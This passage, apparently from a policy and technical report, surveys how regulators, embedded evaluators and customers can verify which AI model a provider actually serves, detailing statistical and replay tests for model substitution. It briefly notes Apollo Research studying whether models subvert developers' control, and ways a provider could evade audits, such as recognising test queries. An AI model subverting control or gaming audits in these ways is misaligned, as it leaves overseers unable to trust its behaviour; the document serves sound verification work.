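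The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests and their pass marks, and release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs from a particular dermatology camera. Its plan might let it retrain the software on new photographs and sell the new version without going back to the FDA, as long as that version still finds at least 95% of cancers in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to accept photographs from ordinary phones, which the plan doesn't cover, it would probably have to go back to the FDA.

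The regulator and the manufacturer agree beforehand which future versions will count as the authorised device. The FDA checks compliance through the manufacturer's quality records, which its inspectors can examine, and does not require cryptographic evidence of which version is running. Similarly, if the provider of a high-risk system planned for a change in the original assessment, the EU's AI Act does not count that change as a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment.

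The approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The skin-cancer software performs one task and has a fairly clear measure of success, but no test set covers everything people ask a chatbot. The approach could still work for narrow changes. A developer might get advance approval to quantize a model if its scores on agreed tests stayed within set limits, or to replace a filter if the new one caught at least as many dangerous requests as the old one. The regulator would then not need a new report for every routine update.

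### What evaluators inside a company can check

Someone has to check the records that these rules rely on. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked the company to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. METR was unable to publish the answers.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes an arrangement that gives METR much more access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such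 as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

With this access, METR might be able to compare the hash of a tested checkpoint with the file on the production servers, read the routing rules and ask engineers which filters are running. The terms Сизов describes do not mention such a check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, says embedded evaluators can verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

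OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI offers them access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as each assessment requires (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", not the public service.

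The individual assignments reflect this:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment of its monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training.
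- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

None of these assignments includes confirming which version the public gets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found access in the pilot much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

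The publication terms could make it harder for an assessor to report a mismatch it found. Transluce may publish results only about released models, so its readers will have to assume that the models it examined inside OpenAI are the ones customers receive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would apply if an engineer mentioned that the public service was running a different checkpoint. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

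Access to people and procedures has an advantage over a proof about weights, because an evaluator inside the company can ask directly about the controls around a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on these controls, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

Evaluators who rely on a company's own tools and staff will tend to miss the same problems the company misses. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the misrouting of August 2025, and an outsider with the same dashboards could easily have missed it. The public also has to trust the evaluator. A UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in a METR report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted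 report because it contained commercially sensitive information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Should the law require technical proof now?

The main argument for requiring proof of deployment is that all the evidence now comes from the company under scrutiny. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. Ansari lists a deployer that lies about its model as one of the adversaries governance has to plan for, and finds that the available mechanisms work mainly when the deployer cooperates.

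Penalties deter cheating only if someone is likely to detect it. If a provider gains *G* by serving a cheaper model, faces a fine *F*, and has a probability *p* of getting caught, the fine outweighs the gain only when

*p* × *F* > *G*

With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine is $10,000 per violation. A large provider could save more than that by quantizing a popular model. The EU's maximum fine is a stronger deterrent. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million, so the expected fine at the same chance of detection is €3 million. Technical proof would raise the chance of detection. It could also expose honest mistakes, which fines do little to prevent when nobody at the company knows about them.

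The first objection to proof of deployment is the computation it requires. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Pogorelec reports that it takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development, but doesn't present them as ready for every answer. Such a proof would also not show whether the filters were running.

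A strict rule could also flood regulators with reports of harmless changes. OpenAI's configuration codes kept changing while the model names stayed the same, and a regulator would learn little from a new report for each code. Records and inspections can work even where mistakes endanger lives, as they do for medical software. The Commission can now inspect the machines that host a model, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The known mismatches at large developers have been bugs or announced policies rather than fraud, but this is weak support for the present approach because outsiders learned of most of those cases from the developers.

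Requiring a proof for every answer seems premature, but a model report could include commitments to the tested weights, instructions and filters, and the developer could keep a dated log of every later change. None of these laws requires this, though it would cost almost nothing. It would give inspectors and embedded evaluators a definite record to compare with the production servers, and a cryptographic proof could be checked against the same record if proofs became affordable. Without this record, even an inspector with full access has to trust the company about which file was tested.

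Commitments and unannounced inspections would probably catch errors and careless substitutions at large developers. They would be less effective against a company prepared to falsify its logs, and less still against a government. Ansari rates no mechanism adequate when the deployer is a highly capable state. They would do nothing for the customers of a small host or reseller that no inspector visits. Those customers can rely only on their contract, consumer law and their own tests of the service.

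## Can a customer tell from the outputs alone?

Often they can, if they also have access to a service they trust to run the claimed model. The customer sends the same prompts to both services and tests whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This usually detects a provider that has switched to a different model entirely, often for less than a dollar. It works much less well if the provider has only cut the model's precision to 8 bits or uses a different model for a small share of requests. It can also flag a provider that serves the claimed model but adds its own hidden instructions.

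For the clinic that asked for Llama 3.3 70B, the trusted source could be Meta's published weights on a rented machine. The clinic can't simply check that the provider's answers match the trusted source's, because the model picks tokens partly at random and words its answers differently each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random choice but doesn't guarantee a match. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested two open-weight models at temperature zero on 100 prompts, and the hosts' outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of small numerical differences between machines and serving software. The clinic therefore has to compare the distribution of the provider's answers with that of the trusted source's.

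### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. The main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings. This gives 250 answers from each source.
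3. Measure the distance between the two sets.
4. Estimate how large that distance would be by chance if both sets came from the same model.
5. Flag the host if the measured distance is larger than 95% of the chance distances.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. If each word is one token, "Take it with food" and "Take it after food" score 3. The discrepancy is then

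MMD = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average similarity between two trusted answers, *B* the average between two of the host's answers, and *C* the average between one of each. Suppose *A* is 12 matching positions, *B* is 14 and *C* is 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the host were running the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

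To find out whether a discrepancy of 8 is large, the customer can pool all 500 answers, randomly split the answers to each prompt into two new sets, and recalculate the discrepancy. The random split removes any real difference between the sources, so repeating it a thousand times shows the customer what discrepancies chance alone produces.

Counting the positions where two answers match captures partial overlap as well as identical answers. A simpler kernel that counted only identical answers would give the customer very little information from ten samples per prompt, because two 50-token answers are rarely identical.

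The power of a test is its probability of flagging a model that is different. Gao and colleagues compared the full-precision weights of five open-weight models with copies stored at 4, 8 and 16 bits, and with copies that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The median power was 77.4%. It was much lower for the 16-bit copies, but this matters little because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for serving a model. The test also detected further training on only 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not.

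Swapping one model for another was easier to detect. Across 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. When Llama 3.1 8B stood in for Llama 3.1 70B, the test detected the swap 75% of the time. A dishonest host of the larger model might well choose that swap, because the smaller one costs far less to run and produces text in a similar style.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's but none from Azure, Deepinfra or Together. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together AI, but the team shared nothing with any provider before publication. Each audit cost less than $1.

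The discrepancy between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test detects a difference but not its cause, so this result doesn't mean that Perplexity was serving another model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could also cause.

### Ranking each answer

A host can easily notice a customer asking the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead asks the host each question once and has the trusted copy answer it 100 times.

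The trusted copy then scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, it lists every possible token at that point from most to least likely and records the chosen token's place in the list. An answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these places, so an answer made of unlikely tokens gets a high score. The rank *r* is the share of the 100 trusted answers that score lower than the host's answer, with ties broken at random. If the host's answer scores higher than 38 of them, *r* is 0.38.

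If the host is running the claimed model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the trusted ones. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose two hosts each answer ten prompts, and the customer sorts the ranks:

| | Ranks, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Host A | 0.09, 0.12, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.91, 0.97 |
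| Host B | 0.38, 0.55, 0.67, 0.74, 0.81, 0.86, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 |

Host A's ranks are spread out. Nine of Host B's ten ranks are above 0.5, which means that it keeps choosing words the claimed model finds unlikely. The Cramér–von Mises test turns this impression into a number:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th lowest rank. With ten prompts, evenly spaced ranks would be 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the formula adds up the squared distances between the actual ranks and those values. Host A scores 0.03 and Host B scores 0.95. An honest host would score above about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the customer flags Host B.

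Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests, giving each 100 answers from the host. They varied the share of answers from a quantized copy between 0% and 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that flagged hosts at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD test | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD test |
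|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies. The rank test did best at finding hidden instructions to ignore safety training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. One host left out the space at the start of every answer, which shifted the text by one character. The MMD test flagged this host every time, but no longer did so reliably after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

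Both tests check whether a set of answers fits the claimed model's distribution. *DiFR* (2025) notes that neither uses a random seed shared with the provider, which would allow a much closer check of each answer.

### What the black-box tests missed

Cai and colleagues tried most of the methods then available to a customer, focusing on the substitutions a provider would make to save money.

Researchers trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copy. Across four models, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. Earlier work had used the same kind of classifier to distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy, and models of different sizes in the same series with about 80%.

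Asking the model about itself was no more helpful here. Even when it named its family correctly, fewer than 5% of its answers about size or precision were right.

Standard benchmarks couldn't distinguish most models from their 8-bit copies either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. The difference might not matter to the clinic, but it is too small for an auditor to determine which weights are running.

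The MMD test did worse than Gao and colleagues' median suggests. On smaller models, it detected a full switch to an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but only if the 8-bit copy supplied most of the answers. When the copy supplied 20% of them, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest one.

Log probabilities looked more promising. Some services return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, and a customer with the weights can calculate the same values and compare them. These values carry far more information than the text, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the same weights produced different values on different chips and versions of the serving software, even in a controlled setting, so a small mismatch doesn't prove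 a substitution. Many customers also can't get the values. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers surveyed returned no log probabilities, and the other seven returned them for at most the top 20 tokens at each position.

Any provider that recognises test queries can also answer them with the genuine model, which would defeat all the methods in this section.

### One-word answers

The later methods are designed to get more evidence from each query. Bruckner asks for a single word, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models favour different answers. When each was asked 30 times in English, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

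Bruckner used ten tasks of this kind, such as naming an animal or flipping a coin, in four languages. Collecting about 326,000 answers from 165 models cost $34.44. He compared the distributions of the models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The median was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

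A verifier has to choose a cut-off between those values. At the cut-off where false alarms and missed substitutions have the same rate, that rate was 7.3% with the full set of 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions asked about 15 times each. This is good enough for screening but not for an accusation. If ten out of 100 endpoints were serving a different model, the full test would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about seven of the other 90.

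Changing hosts makes the test less reliable. The median distance between two hosts of the same model was 0.23. For ten of the 34 pairs of hosts, the distance was within the range for different models, meaning it exceeded the distances between the closest 5% of such pairs. The largest distance, 0.72, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these hosts may have been serving the wrong model, but Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could also explain a large distance.

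The method doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning changes how the model picks its word. Bruckner left those models out, which limits the method's use for checking many of the newest ones.

### When the provider swaps only some answers

A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model on 10% of requests. How much harder this makes detection depends on whether individual answers reveal the substitute.

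Suppose the customer can only compare average scores. Replacing every answer with another model's would shift the average by some amount Δ, so replacing a share *q* shifts it by *q* × Δ. The random error in an average of *n* answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so *n* has to grow in proportion to 1/*q*² to keep the shift equally detectable. If 100 queries are enough to detect a full swap, detecting a 10% swap takes 10,000, and a 1% swap takes a million.

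Now suppose some of the substitute's answers are ones the claimed model would almost never give. The customer needs to see only one of them, so the earlier arithmetic for spot checks applies. If half of the substituted answers are recognisable, about 60 queries give a 95% chance of detecting a 10% swap, and about 600 give the same chance for a 1% swap. The number of queries needed now grows in proportion to 1/*q*, so the customer needs far fewer. But this works only if the genuine model gives such answers much less often than the provider swaps models.

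*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* looks for such answers with IRIS, a method designed for gateways. IRIS prompts the model for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 coin flips, and measures 179 features of each string, including how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on known models estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote each string, and IRIS treats the strings with the lowest probabilities as signs of a substitute.

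The researchers simulated partial substitution by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. The table's second column gives the number of queries needed to distinguish the honest stream from the mixed one with high reliability for the typical pair of models. The third column gives the number expected under the 1/*q*² rule from the same starting point.

| Share of answers substituted | Queries IRIS needed | Queries under the 1/*q*² rule |
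|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 32 | 128 |
| 5% | 64 | 512 |

These figures are for pairs of models that IRIS can tell apart. The version meant for actual audits is more cautious about false alarms, and the number of queries it needs does grow in proportion to 1/*q*². With 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, it caught 85% of swaps and falsely flagged 1.7% of honest streams. That result covers 218 of the 272 pairs. The models in the other 54 were too similar to qualify, often because they came from the same family, so the cheapest and least noticeable swaps are again the hardest to detect.

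IRIS can also estimate how much of the traffic the provider substitutes. Let *f* be the share of suspicious answers from the gateway, *a* the share from the genuine model and *d* the share from the substitute. Then

*q* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

If 13 of 80 answers look suspicious, and the usual rates of suspicious answers are 2% for the genuine model and 50% for the substitute, the estimated share of replaced answers is (0.1625 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 30%. A customer who doesn't know the substitute can set its rate, *d*, to 1 and conclude that the provider is replacing at least about 15% of answers. In the experiments, the estimates were typically within about four percentage points of the true share. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests resellers' services with 16 models from ten families, also estimates this share.

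IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of real hosts serving the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute these to quantization and differences in the low-level software that runs the model. A customer checking whether a host is cheating therefore needs a test that tolerates ordinary variation between hosts.

### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* distinguishes changes that affect all answers slightly from changes that affect a few answers a lot. A higher temperature makes every answer slightly less likely under the claimed model. A substitute model that handles 10% of requests makes some answers very unlikely under the claimed model and doesn't affect the rest.

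The auditor runs each of the host's answers through a trusted copy of the claimed model. For the token at position *t*, the surprise *s*ₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The model's own probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect there, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The answer's score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

An ordinary answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is very unusual. The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so they pick the value that brings the average score closest to zero and then count the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, they run the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and base the limit on the one that produces the most answers above 3. In one version of the test, with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an honest host could have up to seven such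 answers in 200.

Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of answers coming from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. It always detected when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced Qwen3.8-27B. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

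The previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, was much harder to detect. When it supplied 10% of short answers, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which company served it. For one of those companies, the test detected at most 7% of swaps on longer answers, even when it used 400 requests and a quarter of the answers were substituted. A provider that keeps part of its traffic on the previous release might go undetected.

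The researchers also calibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same honest configurations. Both tests then completely failed to detect the 10% swaps on short answers. The researchers had developed a competing method and had to adapt the older tests, but their result agrees with what Cai and colleagues found at 20%.

### Hidden instructions and tool choices

API-TAIL tolerates some differences, but not all. One endpoint had a disclosed system prompt of its own, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

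In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small open-weight models, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The weights never changed, but the MMD test wrongly indicated that the host had swapped the model in ten of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in eight. The single space alone caused this error in the MMD test for three of the five models.

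Hidden instructions have this effect because the provider's model computes each token's probability from text that includes them, while the customer's trusted copy answers without them. The two copies therefore draw their answers from different distributions even though their weights are identical, and the tests detect that difference. Wang and colleagues counted tokens at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the host had added a system prompt.

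They instead look at the model's tool calls. When several tools would do the same job, each model tends to pick some more often than others. They give the model a choice of, say, three calendar tools with equally detailed descriptions and ask it to schedule a meeting. They do this 50 times for each of 20 kinds of task, with the tools in a random order each time, and compare the choices with those of a trusted copy. A hidden instruction to be polite changes the model's wording but usually not its choice of calendar tool.

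Wang and colleagues compared 36 open-weight models in pairs, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs. In the system-prompt experiment, it raised one false alarm in 15. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar.

Of nine real OpenRouter endpoints, seven passed the tool test, two passed the rank test and one passed the MMD test. Nobody outside the companies running the endpoints knows which results were right. The token counts of five endpoints showed signs of hidden text, which suggests at least some failures on the older tests were false alarms.

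This tolerance makes the tool test worse at detecting partial swaps. Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini into a service that was supposed to use only GPT-4o. The test caught the mixture when the smaller model answered 60% of requests but missed it at 50%.

Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on what the provider claimed. If it promised only the right weights, an MMD flag caused by added instructions is a false alarm. If it promised the model with no added instructions, the flag is correct and the tool test misses the violation. A customer could run both tests. A pass on the tool test and a failure on the MMD test would suggest a changed prompt or altered settings rather than a new model, but would not prove it.

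### Closed models

All these tests need a trusted source for comparison. Customers who buy a closed model from a reseller can use the developer's own service. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's service, and the tool choices matched in every case. The tool test also distinguished all 36 pairs of those models, so it would probably have detected an outright swap between two of them. The result is evidence that OpenRouter passed on what OpenAI was serving, but it can't show whether OpenAI was serving the models it named.

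A customer who buys directly from OpenAI can still run Gao and colleagues' test by comparing new answers with last month's instead of with those from the trusted copy. This shows only whether the service has changed since then. A change could come from new weights, a new system prompt or different serving software, and some of these changes might be part of an announced update. If the test finds no change, the customer knows only that the same system is probably still running. The test would not detect that a developer had served a 4-bit copy under the full model's name since launch.

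An evaluator who tested a model before its release is in a slightly better position, because they can save the model's answers and compare them with the public service's answers after launch. A close match on enough prompts would be reasonable evidence that the public is getting the tested system, or one that behaves very similarly on those prompts. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the developer may have added a system prompt or filters for the launch, and the evaluator would have to ask the developer what changed.

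## What can a verifier learn by re-running the answers?

A verifier who holds the model's weights can check a single answer instead of comparing large samples. In a replay, the verifier runs the question and the provider's answer through a reference implementation to see whether the claimed model would have chosen the same tokens. If the verifier also knows the random seed the provider used for sampling, about 300 tokens are enough to tell a model from its 4-bit copy. However, even an honest provider's computation rarely produces exactly the same result twice, which makes replays harder to judge.

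### Why checking is cheaper than answering

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so for a 300-token answer the provider's chips read the weights from memory about 300 times and spend much of the time waiting for data. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, they can run all 300 tokens through the model in one pass and get the logits at every position.

Engineers call the one-pass mode prefill and the token-by-token mode decoding. According to *DiFR*, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at up to 100 times. The gap depends on how many requests the provider decodes together, since those requests share each reading of the weights.

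### Why the same question gets different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

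The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A model's logits come from billions of additions like these. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a different order of addition can change which one has the higher logit, and the tokens that follow may then change too.

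The order in which the chip adds numbers depends on how busy the server is. Providers process requests in batches, and the serving software picks a kernel, a small program for the chip, to suit the batch size. Different kernels add the same numbers in different orders, so the clinic's answer can depend on how many other customers are sending questions at that moment. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

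Replay adds another source of variation, because prefill and decoding group the additions differently. When Xin and colleagues recomputed answers in one pass, between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens had the same log probability as before, down to the last bit. A different type of chip or a new software version can also change the rounding.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which further complicates re-running their answers. These models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once, other customers' requests can affect which experts handle the clinic's tokens, as *DiFR* points out. This effect may be uncommon in current serving software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a result could change with the number of other requests in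 the batch, but never with their content.

### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

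Later work has reduced the slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from switching between them. They fixed the values the server uses to choose a kernel. Generating each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM on the same tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead".

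The built-in modes don't always work for replay. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated answers on several servers, recomputed them by prefill and compared all the logits at 384 positions. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two implementations of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.

| Server and mode | Identical positions out of 384, Llama 3.1 8B | Identical positions out of 384, Gemma 3 4B |
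|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Qin and colleagues used proof-checking software to show that scheduling and caching in their own server, Vosti, cannot change the logits. Vosti is slower than the other two servers in their default modes. A verifier who relied on the label "deterministic" would have wrongly accused an honest host of Gemma 3 4B in all four built-in set-ups.

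Cankaya takes a different approach, which leaves the provider's software alone and records the conditions of each run. Exact replay then requires five pieces of information:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the precision served
- how the provider split the model over several chips
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With these conditions fixed, almost every model Cankaya tested gave identical results on repeated runs. The exceptions were some quantized models whose kernels add numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel units finish.

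The verifier can use different chips from the provider's. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating a GPU. If the provider misreported one request in 1,000, a day's checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false report.

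Cankaya proposes requiring an exact match in agreements between rival states because it leaves an honest provider with no discrepancies to explain. A customer rarely has the information needed for an exact match. The clinic doesn't know which chips its host uses or how many other requests were in the batch, so it needs a test that tolerates some rounding differences.

### Sharing the random seed

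Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, allows for rounding but removes the much larger variation that comes from random sampling. It relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-Max trick, which vLLM and most other modern serving software already use. The software adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *l*ᵢ and *T* are the logit and the temperature, as before, and *g*ᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the usual sampling rule would give it. The software generates the noise from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed and the procedure can generate the same noise and work out which token should have been chosen at every position.

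The score for a token is the winner's total minus the total of the token the provider returned. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

The provider should return the second token. If it returned the first, rounding might be the cause, because a fairly small change in the logits would have put the first token ahead of the second. Rounding is a much less likely explanation if it returned the third.

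The verifier decides how much divergence to accept by running the claimed model on trusted machines, ideally with a range of chips and software that an honest provider might use, and recording the scores. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.15. With 4-bit weights, about one in 100 scored above 1. The verifier caps extreme scores so that one outlier doesn't decide the result, averages the scores over many tokens, and flags a provider whose average is higher than honest runs produce.

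*DiFR* tested three models with up to 30 billion weights. The table covers two of them and shows how often the provider's token was the one the verifier expected. With the 8-bit cache, a common way to save memory, the server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens at lower precision. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
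| Honest, same chips and software as the verifier | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, other chips or several chips | 99% | 97–98% |
| Honest, other serving software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The paper's summary figure of over 98% matching tokens holds for most, but not all, of the honest set-ups. Text is predictable enough that most tokens match even when the provider uses the wrong random numbers (last row), so a single token is weak evidence.

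The evidence becomes strong over a few hundred tokens. The researchers measure it with the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. A stricter version of the measure, which allows at most 1% false positives, was 0.977 with 300 tokens and reached 1 with 1,000. Detecting the 8-bit cache under the same limit took up to 10,000 tokens, or about 20 long answers.

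Token-DiFR needs only one pass per answer, far less work than generating the rank test's 100 trusted answers to every prompt. Because 300 tokens is roughly one long answer, a verifier could also judge answers one at a time when looking for 4-bit copies or bigger changes. The number of answers needed to catch partial substitution would then grow in proportion to 1/*q* instead of 1/*q*². This is an inference from the Token-DiFR results on full replacement, since the experiments didn't test partial substitution.

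### Harder cases

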